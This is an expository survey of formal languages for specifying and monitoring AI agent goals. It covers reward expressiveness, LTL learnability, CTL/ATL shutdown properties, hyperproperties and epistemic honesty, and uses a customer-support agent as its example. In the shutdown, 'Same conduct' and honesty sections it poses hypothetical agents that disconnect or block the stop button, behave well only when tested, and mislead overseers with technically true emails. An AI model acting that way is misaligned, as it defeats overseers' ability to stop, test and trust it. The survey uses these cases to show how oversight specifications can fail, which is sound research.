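Trade-off ranks agents by whichever of their speed and accuracy scores is lower, so an agent with 0.6 for speed and 0.5 for accuracy ranks above one with 0.9 and 0.4. A weighted sum of the two scores is the obvious single reward, but no choice of weights reproduces Trade-off's rankings. With weight *w* on speed and 1 − *w* on accuracy, the sum ranks these two agents correctly only if *w* is below 0.25. Trade-off also ranks an agent with 0.5 for speed and 0.6 for accuracy above one with 0.4 and 0.9, and the sum ranks that pair correctly only if *w* is above 0.75.

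More elaborate Markov rewards fail too. Suppose an agent alternates between chats and emails, starting with either at random, and handles each message either fast or carefully. Its speed is the share of messages it handles fast, and its accuracy is the share it handles carefully. An agent that is fast in one channel and careful in the other scores 0.5 on both measures, while one that works the same way in both channels scores 0 on one measure. Trade-off therefore ranks the two mixed policies equally, and above the two uniform ones.

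Under a Markov reward, each channel contributes separately to the expected sum of rewards. Ranking "careful in chats, fast in emails" above "careful in both" requires a higher reward for a fast email than for a careful one, but ranking "fast in chats, careful in emails" above "fast in both" requires the opposite, so no Markov reward can produce both rankings. Regularised rewards fail for the same reason, because the extra term for each channel depends only on how the agent chooses in that channel.

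This pattern is known as XOR. David Abel and colleagues used it in 2021 to show that Markov rewards cannot express some rankings of policies. Subramani and colleagues adapted that proof and also showed that LTL, reward machines and outer nonlinear rewards can produce the ranking in a small environment like this one. An LTL formula can require a careful message after every fast one and a fast message after every careful one, and a reward machine can store the last choice. An outer nonlinear reward can express the intention more directly. The overseer gives +1 for fast work and −1 for careful work, and scores the policy by minus the absolute value of the expected sum, which penalises imbalance in either direction.

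Abel and colleagues also considered tasks that specify a set of acceptable policies or a ranking of runs, and found tasks of each kind that no Markov reward captures. For small finite environments, they gave polynomial-time algorithms that either construct a Markov reward that captures the task or show that none exists.

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed in 2023 that Markov rewards cannot express most tasks in three broad classes. The first is multi-objective tasks, which include the intention Trade-off. The second is risk-sensitive tasks. For example, a shop may absorb one loss of 100 euros but be ruined by ten in one run. The tenth loss is much worse than the first, but a reward that depends only on the latest step is the same for both unless the state records the running total. The third is modal tasks, such as Shutdown, which depend on what the agent could do as well as on what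 it does.

These results bear on a dispute about whether a single reward is enough. David Silver and colleagues argued in 2021 that maximising one is enough to produce most intelligent behaviour. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 that it is not, particularly for aligning advanced AI. Both could be partly right, because an agent might become very capable by maximising a single reward even if no such reward expresses what its overseer wants.

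### Averages or single runs

"Trade-off" can refer to average scores or to the scores within each run, and the choice affects which languages can express it. Suppose the agent flips a coin once, when the shop switches it on, and the result permanently sets how it works. Heads makes it fast and careless, scoring 0.9 for speed and 0.2 for accuracy. Tails makes it slow and careful, scoring 0.2 for speed and 0.9 for accuracy. Its expected speed and accuracy are both 0.55, but the worse score in any run is 0.2.

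If the overseer means the averages, no function of runs can express Trade-off. The expected value for the coin flip is halfway between the values for the two ways of working, so it can't exceed both. Markov rewards, reward machines, LTL and limit-average rewards therefore can't express Trade-off either. If the overseer means single runs, a function of runs can express it. The single-run reading seems better for the shop, because the coin flip guarantees an agent that is bad at something.

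Expected utility theory also provides a general argument against going beyond functions of runs. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that preferences between gambles maximise the expected value of some function of the outcomes exactly when they meet certain conditions. Under one condition, independence, mixing two options with the same third option does not change which is better. The averages reading violates independence because it makes fast and slow work equally good, but a coin flip between slow and fast better than one between fast and fast. Subramani and colleagues note that if only finitely many runs are possible, and the overseer cares about policies only for the runs they produce, then any ranking that functions of runs cannot express violates independence or a continuity condition. They ask whether more expressive languages would bring much benefit.

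Some such rankings look reasonable, though. Suppose the overseer wants the agent to send a risky refund to an auditor with probability at least one half, so that nobody can count on avoiding an audit, and does not care whether the probability is higher. An outer nonlinear reward can express this with an *f* that jumps from 0 to 1 at one half. A function of runs cannot, because auditing with probability one half would score midway between always and never auditing. It could score the same as always auditing only if never auditing did too.

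An overseer might instead give accuracy absolute priority and use speed only to break ties. In general, no numerical score for policies can express this. Each level of accuracy would need its own interval of scores to fit different speeds, and the intervals could not overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction, but there are more possible levels of accuracy than fractions. In practice, the overseer can round accuracy to whole percentages and add a number below 1 for speed.

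An objective that no single reward expresses may still be easy to optimise. If the overseer has a finite model of the environment, a program can describe each policy by how often it makes each transition, counting later transitions less. The discounted totals for speed and accuracy are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so maximising the smaller total under the averages reading is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. The single-run reading has no such simple form, because it takes the minimum in each run before averaging.

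### "Never" and "almost never"

The privacy rule, G ¬leak, shows a different limit of rewards. Suppose an agent leaks a record with probability α at each moment. If α is zero, the agent satisfies the formula with certainty. If α is above zero, a leak will almost surely happen at some point in an endless run, so the LTL score is 0. An agent that leaks with probability one in a billion per moment therefore scores the same as one that leaks immediately.

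No reward machine can produce this ranking. Subramani and colleagues prove that its score changes continuously as α approaches zero, because rewards far in the future add almost nothing to the discounted sum, and a tiny α is unlikely to cause a leak before then. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 1 at every moment before the first leak, the score is 100 for α = 0 and about 99.99 for α = one in a million. If all leaking policies had the same score, that score would also be the limit as α shrinks to zero, so the policy that never leaks would have it too.

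A reward machine can still distinguish every run with a leak from every run without one, for example by giving −1 at the first leak, but it gives late leaks less weight. This is arguably an advantage, because most overseers would prefer an agent that leaks once in a century to one that leaks daily, whereas the LTL score counts both as total failures.

### Which LTL objectives an agent can learn

The jump between "never" and "almost never" also makes LTL hard to learn. Yang and colleagues consider an agent that must find out by trial how likely each action is to have each effect. In their sense, an objective is learnable if some algorithm meets the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) standard in every finite environment. For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, the algorithm must find a policy within ε of the best score with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of interactions it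 needs may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

They prove that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it has a finite horizon. Approval, Privacy and Reply do not have one, so no algorithm can give this guarantee for any of them, even if Reply is given a deadline.

Their argument starts from a pair of environments that the agent can hardly tell apart. Suppose the shop's agent can send email through two providers. Each email through one provider has probability *p* of putting the shop on a permanent list of trusted senders. Each email through the other has the same probability of getting the shop permanently blocked. The agent does not know which provider is which. The objective is F trusted, "the shop eventually becomes a trusted sender". Always using the right provider satisfies it with probability 1, and always using the wrong one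 never satisfies it.

Suppose *p* is one in a million and the agent can send 100,000 test emails. The probability that it sees either decisive event at least once is at most

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%.

The agent could identify the right provider from a single such event. In the other 90.5% of cases, the test results are the same whichever provider is right, so the agent can only guess. Whatever algorithm it uses, its probability of success is at most 0.095 + 0.905/2, or about 55%, in at least one of the two arrangements.

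No number of tests is guaranteed to be enough, because the number needed depends on *p*, which the agent doesn't know. Yang and colleagues show that to fail with probability at most δ, the agent needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − *p*) interactions. For δ = 5%, this is about 2.3 million if *p* is one in a million and 2.3 billion if *p* is one in a billion. A simulator that can start from any state does not help. The safety property G ¬blocked has the same problem in the same two environments.

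The proof extends this to every formula without a finite horizon. Each such formula has a run that settles into a repeating loop and gets one verdict if the loop continues forever, but after any number of repetitions, a different continuation could give the opposite verdict. For Approval, the loop could be a run without approvals or refunds, where an unapproved refund can violate the formula at any time. For F trusted, it could be a run in which the shop is not yet trusted. Yang and colleagues build the pair of environments around this loop, so that a rare event determines which verdict the run gets.

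In tests on the two environments, existing algorithms for LTL objectives needed many more interactions to succeed 90% of the time as *p* fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every environment. It doesn't imply that an agent will fail in any particular shop, and many real environments may have no rare events that matter this much. But if no decisive event appears in 100,000 test emails, the overseer can't tell from the results whether such events are impossible or just rare. The theorem doesn't apply when the overseer already has a correct model of the environment, because a program can then compute the best policy without any trials.

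### Ways round the theorem

The most direct workaround is to choose an objective with a finite horizon, such as "no unapproved refund in the first 10,000 moments". Plain LTL needs a very long formula for this, but some specification languages can state it briefly. However, the objective gives the agent no reason to avoid an unapproved refund from moment 10,001 onward.

Another option is to assume more about the environment. If the overseer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least one in a thousand, the lower bound for the email example drops to about 2,300 interactions. Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm that gives a full guarantee under such an assumption. But trial and error cannot establish the assumption, because an event that never happened in the trials could be impossible or just very rare. The overseer needs other grounds for it, such as knowledge of how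 the payment system works, and these seem hard to find for customers' behaviour.

The overseer can also accept a best-effort result. Yang and colleagues describe an algorithm for co-safety objectives that stops when its time runs out and returns a policy, along with a bound on how far that policy may be from the best one. The bound is valid but can be as large as 1, which is uninformative.

The remaining option is to change the objective so that the distant future matters less. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, prove that any objective that scores runs is learnable if it is uniformly continuous. This means that for every ε > 0, there is some *H* such that any two runs with the same first *H* moments have scores within ε of each other. The algorithm finds a suitable *H*, treats the task as ending after *H* moments,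 and applies an existing method for fixed-length tasks. If a program can also compute the objective's value to any desired accuracy, the whole learning procedure is computable.

The Approval machine, whose rewards lie between −10 and 1, meets this condition. With a discount factor of 0.99, two runs that agree for the first 926 moments score within 0.1 of each other. With a factor of 0.999, they have to agree for about 11,600. G ¬leak does not meet the condition, because a run that never leaks scores 1 and a run that first leaks just after moment *H* scores 0, however large *H* is.

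Yang and colleagues apply the result to simple reward machines and to two objectives derived from temporal logic. One of these, geometric LTL, gives each temporal operator a random expiry time. If "always" has a one-in-a-thousand chance of expiring at each moment, an agent with a one-in-a-million chance of leaking at each moment satisfies "always no leak" about 99.9% of the time. Under ordinary LTL, the same agent would satisfy it with probability 0, because "always" never expires.

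"Learnable" has a weaker meaning in the 2023 result than in the theorem about LTL. The number of interactions must have a bound that depends only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but the bound doesn't have to be polynomial, so it could be far too large to be useful. The condition is also only sufficient, so an objective that fails it may still be learnable.

Discounting does not help the agent find out which email provider to use. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 when the shop becomes a trusted sender, with a discount factor of 0.999. Always using the right provider is then worth only about 0.001, because the reward will probably come so late that discounting reduces it to almost zero. Always using the wrong provider is worth 0. With a tolerance of 0.1, both policies count as near-optimal, so the agent meets the guarantee even if it chooses the wrong provider and the shop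 eventually gets blocked forever.

A discount factor closer to 1 makes the distant future count for more. For some discounted versions of LTL, the best policy is also best for the original formula once the factor is close enough to 1. But Yang and colleagues point out that this threshold depends on the environment's transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know.

Expressiveness and learnability sometimes conflict. If a language can require that something never happen over an endless run, and give no credit for "almost never", no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal learning for that objective in every environment. Other kinds of expressive power do not cause this problem. The averages reading of Trade-off cannot be expressed by any function of runs, yet it is probably learnable if speed and accuracy are discounted sums. Small errors in the agent's estimate of the environment change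 each sum, and therefore the smaller of the two, only slightly.

### How fast an agent can learn from a reward machine

A guarantee for the final policy does not limit how badly the agent behaves while it learns. Regret measures that behavior as the total reward the agent loses during learning, compared with the best policy.

In 2023, Hippolyte Bourel and colleagues gave the first regret bounds specific to reward machines. Their algorithms use each experience to learn about all machine states. This improves the bound by a factor proportional to the number of machine states, compared with a method that learns about each pair of environment state and machine state separately.

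Xiaofeng Lin and Xuezhou Zhang improved on this in 2024 for runs of fixed length. For long enough learning periods, their regret bound grows like √(*HOAT*), ignoring logarithmic factors, where *H* is the length of a run, *O* the number of environment states, *A* the number of actions and *T* the total number of steps. This matches the known lower bound and does not depend on the number of machine states. So if an overseer combines ten rules into a machine with a million states, the learning algorithm does not need a million times as much experience, provided it has access to the machine.

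However, the bound takes this simple form only once *T* reaches *H*³*O*³*A*². For a shop with just 100 states, five actions and runs of ten moments, that is 25 billion steps. The result is therefore better evidence of how the difficulty scales than of how much training a real agent needs.

### Temporal formulas with graded values

An objective can be learnable in theory and still give an agent little to learn from. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, an untrained agent may never receive it. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2026) addresses this with a quantitative version of LTL on finite runs. Propositions and formulas have values between 0 and 1. "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value over the run, and "eventually" takes the largest. A program translates each formula into a monitor that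 gives the agent rewards throughout the run.

The language suits the single-run reading of Trade-off, because the value of "speed and accuracy" is the lower of the two scores. But a formula that starts with "always" takes its value from the worst moment of the run. One answer with an accuracy of 0.1 brings the value down to 0.1, even if the other 999 answers score 0.9 on both. The overseer also needs a labelling function that grades speed and accuracy on comparable scales, because otherwise the minimum means little.

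Runs are finite, and as long as they also have a maximum length, the theorem about LTL is not an obstacle. In the experiments, agents with graded monitors did at least as well as agents with pass-fail monitors, and in some environments they learned faster and completed more of the task.

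## Which intentions are not about a single run?

Most of the languages so far can only state requirements on individual runs, so they cannot express Shutdown, Same conduct or Honesty.

### A stop that remains possible

On one reading, Shutdown requires that whatever state the agent has reached, some continuation still leads to a stop. Computation tree logic (CTL), which Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson introduced in 1981, can express this as

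AG EF stop.

CTL pairs every temporal operator with a quantifier over the runs that continue from the current state. The quantifier A means "on all of these runs" and E means "on at least one". EF stop is true in any state from which a stop is reachable, and AG EF stop is true if a stop is reachable from every state the agent can reach.

The formula doesn't require the agent ever to stop. *Temporal logic, CTL* (Tripakis, 2019) gives a similar two-state example, in which a system can always recover from a fault but stays in the faulty state forever on one run. The LTL formula F stop is too strict for the shop because it requires the agent to stop on every run.

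No LTL formula is equivalent to AG EF stop. A system satisfies an LTL formula if all its runs do, so if we remove some of the runs, the smaller system still satisfies the formula, as Kfoury (2018) points out in *Model-Checking*. Suppose the agent has two states, *working* and *stopped*. From *working* it can stay or move to *stopped*, where it remains. This system satisfies AG EF stop. If we remove the transition from *working* to *stopped*, the only run left is the one on which the agent works forever, which was already a run of the original system. An LTL formula equivalent to AG EF stop would be true of the original system, and therefore also of the smaller one. But the smaller system violates AG EF stop, since the agent can no longer stop.

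The proof uses only the fact that LTL formulas are evaluated on each run separately, so it applies to every other language with this property, however expressive. It also explains why a log cannot settle the question, since both systems could produce a log of the agent working all day.

Checking a CTL formula on a model is fast. To check AG EF stop, a program starts with the states in which "stop" is true and repeatedly adds every state that has a transition into the set. When no states are left to add, the set contains exactly the states that satisfy EF stop, and the program tests whether every reachable state is in it. *Branching Time Versus Linear Time* (Katoen, 2019) gives the running time as proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula.

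CTL is easier to check than LTL, but it cannot express FG settled, "the agent eventually settles on one template for good". Even when both languages can express a property, the LTL formula may be much shorter. Katoen's example is the property that no route through a network of *n* points visits each point exactly once. LTL can express this with a formula of polynomial length, whereas the obvious CTL formula lists all *n*! orders, and no CTL formula of polynomial length exists unless P = NP. An overseer who needs both kinds of rule can use CTL\*, which contains both languages. Its model checking is PSPACE-complete, like that of LTL.

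The overseer can also use the result of the CTL search to define a new proposition, *stoppable*, that is true in exactly the states satisfying EF stop. Shutdown then becomes the LTL formula G stoppable, which a program can check along one run. This doesn't contradict the proof, because cutting a transition changes which states are stoppable. But computing the proposition requires a correct model of the whole system, so a log alone is still not enough.

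A similar technique works in synthesis, which means building a system from a specification. *CTL\* Synthesis via LTL Synthesis* (2017) reduces CTL\* synthesis to LTL synthesis without raising the complexity, although the resulting system may have to be larger. The system gets extra outputs that indicate which inputs would lead to a stop, and an LTL formula can require that following those inputs does lead to a stop.

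### A stop that the overseer can force

AG EF stop may be true even though the agent has to cooperate. Suppose a stop requires the overseer to press a button and the agent to confirm:

| | Agent confirms | Agent ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer presses | stopped | working |
| Overseer waits | working | working |

A stop is always possible here, but an agent that ignores every press will never stop. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, call this "collaborative possibility". They contrast it with "adversarial possibility", which in this case would mean that the overseer can bring about a stop whatever the agent does. Their alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express this by naming the players who have the power:

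AG ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F stop.

A model for ATL is a game in which every player chooses a move in each state, and the moves together determine the next state. The formula ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F stop is true if the overseer has a strategy that leads to a stop whatever the other players do.

The program again searches backwards from the states where "stop" is true, but now it adds a state only if the overseer has a move that leads into the set under every possible response. In the example, pressing the button can lead back to *working*, so the program never adds *working* and the formula is false. If a press stopped the agent with or without confirmation, the formula would be true.

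This search takes time proportional to the number of transitions times the length of the formula. With a million states, five moves for the overseer and 20 for the agent, there are up to 100 million transitions, which is manageable. Each additional player multiplies the transition count by that player's number of moves.

ATL also has an advantage when a system consists of several components. Suppose a vendor proves that its shutdown module satisfies EF stop. After the shop installs the module, other components may interfere and make a stop impossible. But if the module can force a stop on its own, it can still force one as part of a larger system, as Alur and colleagues note.

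ATL allows only one temporal operator after the names of the players. ATL\* allows any LTL formula there, such as

⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩(GF stop ∧ G(complaint → F answer)).

This means that the overseer can stop the agent again and again, perhaps for maintenance, and still ensure that every complaint gets an answer. A single strategy has to achieve both aims. Finding one is closely related to LTL synthesis and has the same complexity:

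| Logic | Players' information | Model checking |
|---|---|---|
| ATL | complete | P-complete |
| ATL\* | complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| ATL, one player at a time | partial | EXPTIME-complete |
| ATL, players who cooperate | partial | undecidable |

### When supervisors see different screens

The results for complete information assume that the overseer sees the whole state of the system. A real overseer probably sees only part of it, such as what a dashboard shows. With partial information, a strategy has to choose the same move in any two situations that look alike to the player. The table's results for partial information assume perfect recall, meaning that a strategy can use everything the player has observed so far.

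For a single supervisor, a program can track the set of states the system might be in. There can be exponentially many such sets, which is why the complexity rises from P to EXPTIME. If two supervisors with different dashboards have to act together, no algorithm can decide in general whether they can guarantee a result.

Alur and colleagues based this undecidability result on a personal communication from Mihalis Yannakakis, and no full proof appeared for years. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) gave one in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. For any program, they construct a game in which players 1 and 2 can keep the proposition "ok" true forever, whatever player 3 does, if and only if the program never halts. Player 3's choices split the game into many possible histories, each representing one cell of the program's memory. Player 1 cannot tell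 some neighbouring histories apart, and player 2 cannot tell others apart. Each must make the same move in histories that look alike to them, which forces the cells to change together as the program prescribes. Players 1 and 2 can therefore keep "ok" true only by simulating the program correctly.

The problem becomes decidable if the players' observations form a hierarchy (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018, *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall*). In the shop, this would hold if the head of support could see everything the shift supervisor sees. So giving one of the two supervisors access to the other's dashboard can make the check possible.

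An overseer can often avoid reasoning about strategies by deciding in advance how to stop the agent. If the plan is simply to press the button, and nobody else can affect whether the overseer presses it, CTL is enough:

AG(EX pressed ∧ (pressed → AF stop)).

The overseer can always press the button at the next moment, and after a press the agent stops on every continuation. The plan doesn't depend on what the overseer sees, so it works even when the overseer has only partial information.

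### Testing the stop button every hour

An overseer without a reliable model might replace Shutdown with a rule about single runs, G(pressed → X stop), and press the button every hour to test it. The overseer can then check the log to see whether the agent stopped at the next moment after each press.

An agent could pass all these tests by disconnecting the button at five past every hour and reconnecting it at five to the next. The overseer couldn't stop the agent for 50 minutes of each hour, yet no run with presses only on the hour would violate the rule. Pressing at random times would catch this agent quickly, since each press would have a five-in-six chance of coming while the button was disconnected. But it would probably miss an agent that disconnects the button only once, just before doing something the overseer would want to stop.

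The rule also permits an agent that prevents every press, for example by locking the overseer out of the control panel, because a log with no presses contains no violation. The CTL formula excludes such an agent with the condition EX pressed, which no rule about single runs can express.

### Comparing a test with real work

Same conduct requires the agent to act the same way whether or not someone is testing it. It is a hyperproperty, a property of a set of runs taken together. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider coined the term in 2008, but Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, traces examples back to much older work on computer security. One is noninterference, the requirement that secret inputs have no effect on what an outsider can observe. Same conduct has the same form, where the secret input is whether a test is under way.

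HyperLTL, which dates from 2014, extends LTL with the quantifiers ∀π, "for every run π", and ∃π, "for some run π". The proposition refund_π is true if run π has a refund at the present moment, and all runs advance in step. Same conduct becomes

∀π ∀π′. (same actions) W (different inputs),

where "same actions" abbreviates

(refund_π ↔ refund_π′) ∧ (answer_π ↔ answer_π′)

and "different inputs" abbreviates

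¬((complaint_π ↔ complaint_π′) ∧ (approval_π ↔ approval_π′)).

In any two runs, the agent must act the same way until a customer or supervisor does something different. The proposition "test" is not one of the inputs, so a difference in its value never justifies different behaviour.

LTL cannot express this rule, as merging two systems shows. In one system, a test is always under way, and the agent always waits for approval before it issues a refund. In the other, there is never a test, and the agent never waits. Both systems satisfy Same conduct because each agent is consistent. If an LTL formula were equivalent to Same conduct, every run of both systems would satisfy it, and so would a merged system containing all of these runs. But the merged system violates Same conduct, because its agent waits for approval only during tests.

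An overseer can never refute Same conduct by watching one run, because the agent might do the same on every other run with the same inputs. The overseer can refute the rule with two logs if they have the same inputs up to some moment at which the agent's actions differ. No number of logs can confirm the rule, because the next run might break it. Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019) make both points about rules of this kind in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*.

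CTL and CTL\* can't express the rule either, even though they quantify over runs. Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues explain in *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) that when a CTL\* formula introduces a second run, the rest of the formula can no longer refer to the first.

### Checking two copies at once

A program can check Same conduct on a model by self-composition. It runs two copies of the model side by side, so that each run of the combined system is a pair of runs of the original. The part of the formula after the quantifiers is then an ordinary LTL formula about the combined system, which an LTL model checker can check.

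Coenen and colleagues point out that the complexity is the same as for LTL, both in the size of the model and in the length of the formula. However, the combined system is much bigger, since a model with a million states has a trillion pairs of states.

A more serious problem is that the formula compares only runs with identical inputs. Suppose the testers always use invented customers whose addresses don't exist, and the labelling function records the addresses. No test then has the same inputs as any real run, so the agent can behave differently in tests without violating the formula. An AI agent could recognise a test from clues like these without any explicit signal. The overseer can leave the addresses out of the propositions, so that the formula treats the two kinds of customer alike. But the formula would then also forbid the agent to treat addresses differently for good reasons, such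 as refusing to send a replacement to an address that doesn't exist.

### Agents that act at random

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so two runs may differ even if their inputs are the same. The formula for Same conduct would count this as a violation. One solution is to treat the random numbers as an input, so that the formula compares only runs in which they are the same. The overseer then needs access to those numbers.

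Another solution is to require that anything the agent does in real work could also have happened in a test:

∀π ∃π′. G(test_π′ ∧ same inputs ∧ same actions).

This version is rather weak because it leaves out probabilities. An agent can satisfy it while issuing an unapproved refund on half of all real occasions but on only one in a million test occasions.

It is also much harder to check. The formula has one quantifier alternation, a change from "for every" to "for some". The standard algorithm for such formulas has to complement an automaton, meaning that it constructs another one that accepts exactly the runs the original rejects. This can make the automaton exponentially larger, and each further alternation can add another exponential. Finkbeiner's survey gives these results, where the figures for model checking depend on the number of states in the model:

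| Quantifiers | Model checking | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| only ∀ | NL-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| ∃, then ∀ | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| ∀, then ∃ | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
| *k* alternations | complete for (*k* − 1)-fold exponential space | undecidable in general |

PSPACE-completeness is a bigger problem here than it was for LTL, because the work can grow exponentially with the number of states, not just with the length of the formula. A model with 40 states could in principle lead to about a trillion combinations. If the model has no loops, for instance because every run is a ticket that closes after a few steps, checking rules with one alternation is only NP-complete or coNP-complete.

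Coenen and colleagues avoid complementing the automaton by treating the check as a game. One player builds the real run step by step, and the other tries to build a matching test run. If the second player has a winning strategy, the rule holds. The rule can also hold when the second player has no winning strategy, because that player doesn't know what will happen later in the real run. Suppose the agent chooses between a refund and a voucher at the last moment in real work, but makes the choice secretly one moment earlier in tests. Every real run has a matching test run, but the second player has to guess which one before the real choice is made. Coenen and colleagues solve this with prophecy variables, which reveal a future choice to the second player without changing how the system behaves.

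Consistency is undecidable for formulas with ∀ followed by ∃ because they can require infinitely many different runs. *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications* (Beutner, Carral and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two requirements. Each run must receive a message exactly once and send it on at the next moment, and whenever a run sends a message, some run must receive one at that moment. A run that receives at moment 0 sends at moment 1, so another run must receive at moment 1 and send at moment 2, and so on forever. Formulas that can force such chains can also describe computations of unlimited length.

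An overseer can still check whether one rule of the "only ∀" kind implies another, because a counterexample has the decidable form "∃, then ∀". That would let the overseer compare the shop's version of Same conduct with a regulator's. For other formulas, tools sometimes succeed. *Checking Satisfiability of Hyperproperties using First-Order Logic* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) presents FOLHyper, which translates HyperLTL into first-order logic and passes the result to a theorem prover. It was the first tool that could prove contradictions between formulas with any pattern of quantifiers, although on some formulas it returns "unknown" or never finishes.

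Synthesis from HyperLTL is undecidable even for formulas with only universal quantifiers (∀). A designer can ensure Same conduct more directly by building an agent that never receives the test signal, as long as its other inputs don't reveal it.

### Passing every test

The usual single-run substitute for Same conduct requires the agent to follow the shop's other rules whenever it is tested, for example G(test ∧ refund → approved). The overseer can check this on each test log separately. But an agent that waits for approval in every test, and never otherwise, satisfies this requirement.

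A stricter substitute is a rulebook that prescribes exactly one action for each history of complaints and approvals. If every run follows the rulebook, no two runs with the same inputs can differ, so Same conduct holds. The overseer can also check each run alone. However, the overseer has to check real work as well as tests, and an agent with discretion over how to answer a customer would constantly violate such a rulebook. If the rulebook leaves some choices open, the agent can make them differently in tests than in real work without breaking any rule.

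### Knowledge and belief

Honesty requires that the agent never lead the overseer to believe something it knows is false. Suppose the fact is whether a customer's refund has arrived. The agent sees the bank's notices, which are always correct, and the overseer sees only the agent's emails, one moment after the agent sends them.

Temporal epistemic logic adds knowledge operators to temporal logic. Under perfect recall, K_agent φ is true at a given moment if φ is true at that moment on every possible run that has looked the same to the agent so far (Finkbeiner, 2021, *Model Checking Algorithms for Hyperproperties*). By this definition, the agent knows whether the refund has arrived. An overseer who reads the agent's email saying "the refund has arrived" knows this is true only if the agent doesn't send that email falsely on any possible run.

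Knowledge alone is not enough to express Honesty. The actual run is always among the runs that look the same, so nobody can know something false. The formula

G ¬(K_agent ¬arrived ∧ K_overseer arrived)

is therefore true of every system, including one whose agent lies in every email.

The overseer needs an operator for belief, which can be mistaken. Yoram Moses and Yoav Shoham proposed in 1993 to define belief as knowledge relative to an assumption. Let *accurate* mean that all the agent's emails so far have been accurate. Then B_overseer φ can stand for K_overseer(accurate → φ), meaning that φ is true on every run that fits what the overseer has seen and on which the agent's emails were accurate. For the refund, Honesty becomes

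G((email ∧ K_agent ¬arrived ∧ ¬B_overseer arrived) → X(B_overseer arrived → arrived)).

If the agent sends an email knowing that the refund hasn't arrived, and the overseer then comes to believe that it has, the refund must have arrived by then. An agent that falsely writes "the refund has arrived" violates the formula.

The definition of belief has to change once the overseer catches the agent in a lie. No run then fits both the evidence and the assumption that the agent is honest, so under the original definition the overseer would count as believing everything. The overseer also needs a separate formula for each fact that the agent might misrepresent.

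### The cost of remembering everything

To evaluate K_overseer, a program has to track the set of states the system might be in, as it does for ATL with partial information. Nested knowledge, such as "the agent knows that the overseer knows", is harder still because the program may have to track sets of these sets. A model with only four states has 16 sets of states and 65,536 sets of those sets.

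Ron van der Meyden and Nikolay Shilov showed in 1999 that model checking is decidable for LTL with knowledge operators and perfect recall, but that its complexity is non-elementary, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time for all formulas. The problem is undecidable if the language also includes common knowledge, where everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

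The formula for Honesty contains no nested knowledge, so checking it avoids the worst of this complexity. Checking also takes much less computation if the overseer's knowledge depends only on what is currently on the screen. But such an overseer forgets yesterday's emails, so the model would leave out false beliefs that come from combining several of them.

HyperLTL can't replace the knowledge operators in general, because it can't compare all runs only up to the present moment. HyperQPTL, which Finkbeiner describes in the same 2021 paper, adds quantifiers over propositions, and a quantified proposition can mark when the comparison ends. Every formula with knowledge operators therefore has an equivalent in HyperQPTL, where model checking is still decidable.

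### What the formula leaves out

The formula rules out a false belief that follows an email, even if the email did not cause it. Suppose the agent emails the overseer about a delivery, and at the same moment a colleague mistakenly tells the overseer that the refund has arrived. If the model includes such remarks and the overseer trusts them, the agent violates the formula although it did nothing wrong.

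One repair is to add the counterfactual condition that the overseer would not have formed the belief without the email. A language with quantifiers over runs can compare the actual run with one on which the agent sends nothing. But there may be many such runs, and the overseer might phone the bank on some of them and not on others. Choosing the right one requires a theory of what depends on what, which the logic doesn't include. The condition also fails when two agents send the same false message. Either email alone would have misled the overseer, so neither agent counts as the cause.

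Intent is harder to capture. We can add K_agent X B_overseer arrived, "the agent knows that the overseer will believe the refund has arrived", but this only expresses foresight. Suppose one agent sends a standard confirmation because the law requires it, knowing that the overseer will misread it, and another agent chooses the same wording because the overseer will misread it. Their runs and their knowledge can be identical. They differ in how they make decisions, since the second agent would have written something else if this wording had not been misleading.

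The knowledge operator also overstates what the agent knows, because it counts the agent as knowing everything that follows from what it has observed, however hard the inference is. An agent that received all the relevant notices but failed to connect them would count as dishonest, even though it had only made a mistake.

### True emails that mislead

A practical substitute for Honesty is to require every statement in the agent's emails to be true. For example, G(says_issued → issued) requires that whenever an email says the agent has issued the refund, it has. This is a safety property, and a program can check it by comparing the emails with the payment records.

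Suppose the agent issues a refund at 10:04 and the bank returns the money at 10:05 because the account is closed. When the overseer asks at noon whether the customer's problem is solved, the agent replies that it issued the refund at 10:04. The reply is true, so the agent has satisfied the rule, but the overseer now believes the customer has the money.

The overseer could tighten the rule by requiring every email about a payment to list all the bank's notices about it. The agent could then comply by attaching a 400-line transaction history with the returned payment on line 212.

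## How much of an agent's instructions can be checked while it acts?

An overseer can find false statements about refunds by reading a log, but by then the emails have gone out and the money may have left the account. A monitor between the agent and its tools can check each call before it takes effect and block any that would break a rule. However, the monitor has information only about the run so far, which limits the rules it can enforce.

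### Stopping the agent

Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that can only halt an agent can enforce only safety properties. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bases its monitor for AI agents on this result.

The monitor must stop every run that would violate the rule and leave compliant runs alone. If it halts the agent after some sequence of moments, it would also halt every other run that begins with the same sequence. No compliant run can therefore begin that way, so the violation was already certain when the monitor halted the agent, as the definition of a safety property requires.

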